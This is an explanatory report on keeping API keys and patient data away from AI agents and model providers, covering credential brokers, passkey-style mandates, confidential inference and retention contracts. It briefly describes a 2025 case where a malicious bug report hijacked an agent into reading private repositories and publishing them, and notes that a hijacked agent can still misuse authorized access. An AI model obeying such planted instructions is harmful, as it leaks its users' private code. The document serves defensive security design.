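In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 checks on their company's own broker in September 2026, and all 16 passed. A GitHub request succeeded, and the key did not appear in the agent's environment, the file locations they checked or requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive. They did not test redirects, which could send a request on to another address. One connection to a different service failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request, but nothing leaked.

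Brokers leave some gaps:

- If a service answers with a new access token, the token enters the sandbox unprotected. A secret scanner on the agent's incoming text could catch many of these, since they often have a fixed format.
- Some programs use the key to calculate a signature instead of sending it. They can't do this with a dummy value.
- A hijacked agent can still ask the broker to do anything the key allows. Kenney and colleagues rated the risk from overly powerful connections at 20 out of 25 without a broker and 15 with one.

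In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) try to narrow the last gap with a broker that permits specific actions instead of general use of a key. They have built a prototype and planned an evaluation, but report no evaluation results.

### A database call through a broker

Replacing a dummy value often fails with databases. In PostgreSQL's standard login, for instance, the program proves that it knows the password without sending it, so the broker has no dummy password to replace and must log in itself. Here is how it might handle the reminder task, with invented figures.

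1. The model calls a tool named `reminder_failures` with yesterday's date. The call contains no password and no query.
2. The agent program passes the call to the broker, which runs under a separate account that the agent's commands can't read. The broker checks that this task may use the tool and that the date is valid.
3. The broker logs in to the database with its own password. Its account can read only three columns: the date, the status and the error code.
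4. It runs a fixed query: `SELECT error_code, count(*) FROM reminders WHERE sent_on = ? AND status = 'failed' GROUP BY error_code`. The question mark stands for the date.
5. The broker returns two lines to the agent: `SENDER_EXPIRED 412` and `BAD_NUMBER 3`.
6. The model tells the developer that the clinic's registration as a sender has probably expired.

With unrestricted access, the model might have fetched all 415 failed reminders, each with a name, a phone number and a clinic. A filter with 96% recall would miss about 50 of those 1,245 details. The broker gives the model no patient details, so the filter's recall doesn't matter.

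This works only because error codes come from a fixed list. If the column held messages such as "could not reach Maria Lopez", grouping them would put names in the context, and the company would need a redactor again. The three patients with bad numbers still need help, so a second tool could show staff one record at a time without sending it to the model.

### Keys that cannot be copied

The broker still holds an ordinary key, which works for anyone who steals it. In November 2026, Ganesan proposed replacing such keys with the method behind passkeys, which let people log in to websites without a password. Docker's sandboxes already do something similar for SSH, a common way to log in to other computers. There, the agent can request a signature but cannot read the key that makes it.

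In Ganesan's design, a security chip in the laptop creates a separate private key for each service and never releases it. A person then uses their own passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services and actions the agent may use and when the permission expires. To log in, the agent goes through these steps:

1. The service sends a random challenge.
2. The agent program, not the model, records which service it is connected to.
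3. A separate program checks the mandate and has the chip sign the challenge, the service's address and the requested action.
4. The service checks the signature and issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

A copied signature is useless because each challenge works only once and for only one service. For risky actions, such as publishing a software package, the person must also approve the specific action, perhaps on a phone.

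Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three of five real incidents and contained the other two. In one of those two, from 2025, a malicious bug report led an agent to read private code repositories and publish their contents. A mandate that named the permitted repositories would have stopped the agent from reaching any others. These are judgements about a design that Ganesan has not fully built. Services would also have to support the design, and those that don't would fall back on a broker with ordinary tokens.

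Even then, a hijacked agent could misuse any service it is authorized to access, and people may approve requests without reading them. Protecting the key also does not protect patient records that a service returns after a valid login.

### Hiding the text from the provider

The surest way to keep text from a model provider is not to send it. A company can do this by running the model on its own computers. The model can then read everything unredacted, although the agent may still pass details to the wrong person.

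The drawback is usually lower quality, but narrow tools reduce the loss. In Bogliolo's test, the smallest Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, got 6 of 51 runs completely right when it wrote its own queries and 42 of 51 with the narrow tools. Choosing from five tools is much easier than writing a correct query. The result is weak evidence about harder work such as finding a fault in a large program, where Agyemang and colleagues expect a model of that size to fall well short of leading models.

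They also compared ways to use a remote model without letting its operator read the text. The table gives their assessment as of April 2026.

| Method | Main weakness | Speed | Practical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware enclave | Flaws or tampering in the hardware | Little delay | To a limited extent |
| Split inference | Text sometimes recoverable from the numbers sent | Moderate delay | Research only |
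| Multi-party computation | Servers that secretly cooperate | 100 to 1,000 times slower | Research only |
| Homomorphic encryption | Speed | 10,000 to 100,000 times slower | Research only |

A hardware enclave is a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's operator can't normally look into. Before sending anything, the customer's program checks a hardware-signed statement of exactly which code is running inside. The enclave then decrypts the text and runs the full model on it, so the answers don't get worse. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia offer versions of the technology, but Agyemang and colleagues rate the cost as high.

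Multi-party computation divides the text among several servers so that no single one can read it. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on encrypted text without decrypting it. Homomorphic encryption would turn a 10-second model response into one that takes between 28 hours and 12 days, and an agent may need twenty responses for one task.

### Promises from the provider

Most companies that send sensitive text to a remote model rely on a contract instead of redaction. In a no-retention agreement, the provider commits to not storing the prompt or the answer after it replies. HIPAA requires a clinic to sign a business associate agreement with any outside firm that will handle patient information for the clinic. Once the agreement is in place, the clinic may send records unredacted.

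These agreements cover only some features, which matters more for agents than for chat. The table shows part of the list in Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

| Feature | No retention | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls to a model | Yes | Yes |
| Commands run on the customer's own computer | Yes | Yes |
| Fetching web pages | Yes | No |
| Running code on Anthropic's servers | No | No |
| Anthropic's connector for MCP tools | No | No |
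| Agents hosted by Anthropic | No | No |

Anthropic's credential vaults are part of its hosted agents, which its HIPAA coverage excludes. A clinic that used the vaults to protect its keys would lose coverage for the patient records the agent reads. To keep coverage, it could run its own credential broker and make ordinary calls to the model. For HIPAA customers, Anthropic's servers reject most requests that use an uncovered feature. They don't do this for customers with only a no-retention agreement, so a developer can switch on a feature that the agreement doesn't cover.

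How long data is kept also depends on the model. Unless it expressly agrees otherwise, Anthropic keeps data for 30 days when customers use its strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, even on other companies' cloud platforms. Clinics can still use these models under a business associate agreement in some set-ups, since HIPAA doesn't require immediate deletion.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to detect misuse without holding customers' text. In August, OpenAI began testing a system that would send it only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic is phasing in a system that stores monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, according to its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*.

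Even the strictest agreement has exceptions. Anthropic may keep conversations for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag them. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it must report by law. Courts can also override a deletion schedule. OpenAI removes ordinary business customers' text from its logs after 30 days unless it is "legally required to retain" it.

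The customer can't easily check that the provider has deleted anything. A contract lets the customer complain or sue after a breach, which is considerable leverage against a large company with a reputation to protect, but it can't make a leaked diagnosis private again. The contract also doesn't bind the other services that the agent calls.

### What redaction adds

Redaction can catch some of what these protections let through. The table applies both to the reminder task.

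| Secret | Protection without a detector | What redaction can add |
|---|---|---|
| API key | A broker holds it | Catches new tokens that services return and old keys left in files |
| Patient's details | The query leaves them out, and a business associate agreement covers the rest | Removes many names and numbers from free-text messages |
| Product plan | The agent can't open the notes folder | Very little, unless the company has listed the product's name |

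A filter is also cheap, runs on the company's own computers and needs no cooperation from the provider. A company can install one in a day, while rewriting its database tools may take months. The provider never receives the text that the filter removes, so it can't keep it, flag it or hand it to a court.

Redaction could still do harm if people trust it too much. A clinic that would never have connected an agent to its records might do so because it trusts the software to remove sensitive data. There seems to be no direct evidence on how often this happens. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code but were more confident in its security. The parallel is loose because those assistants wrote code rather than checking it for leaks.

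A filter that misses a share m of sensitive items increases leaks only if people send more than 1/m times as much sensitive material as they would without it. With 96% recall, m is 4%, so people would have to send more than 25 times as much. In RedacBench, masking left about half to two thirds of confidential business facts in place, so the threshold for those is only about 1.5 to 2 times as much.

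One decision can give an agent more than twenty-five times as much data, although someone typing into a chat window is unlikely to share that much more. Suppose a nurse would have pasted in three patients' names by hand. With a filter installed, the clinic instead connects the agent to 1,000 records, and the filter misses 40 names.

A company can reduce this risk through how it sets up the filter. Kenney and colleagues recommend blocking any key that a user pastes into a prompt and offering a connection through a broker instead. This teaches the user a safer method, which silently cleaning the text would not do. Agyemang and colleagues' strict mode refuses doubtful requests, which also helps, though a filter can't refuse a request because of a secret it didn't notice.

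A company can also decide what the agent may read as if the filter didn't exist. If the clinic would let the provider see those 1,000 records unredacted under its contract, it has already accepted the risk of the 40 missed names. Otherwise, a filter that misses 40 names is a poor reason to connect the database.
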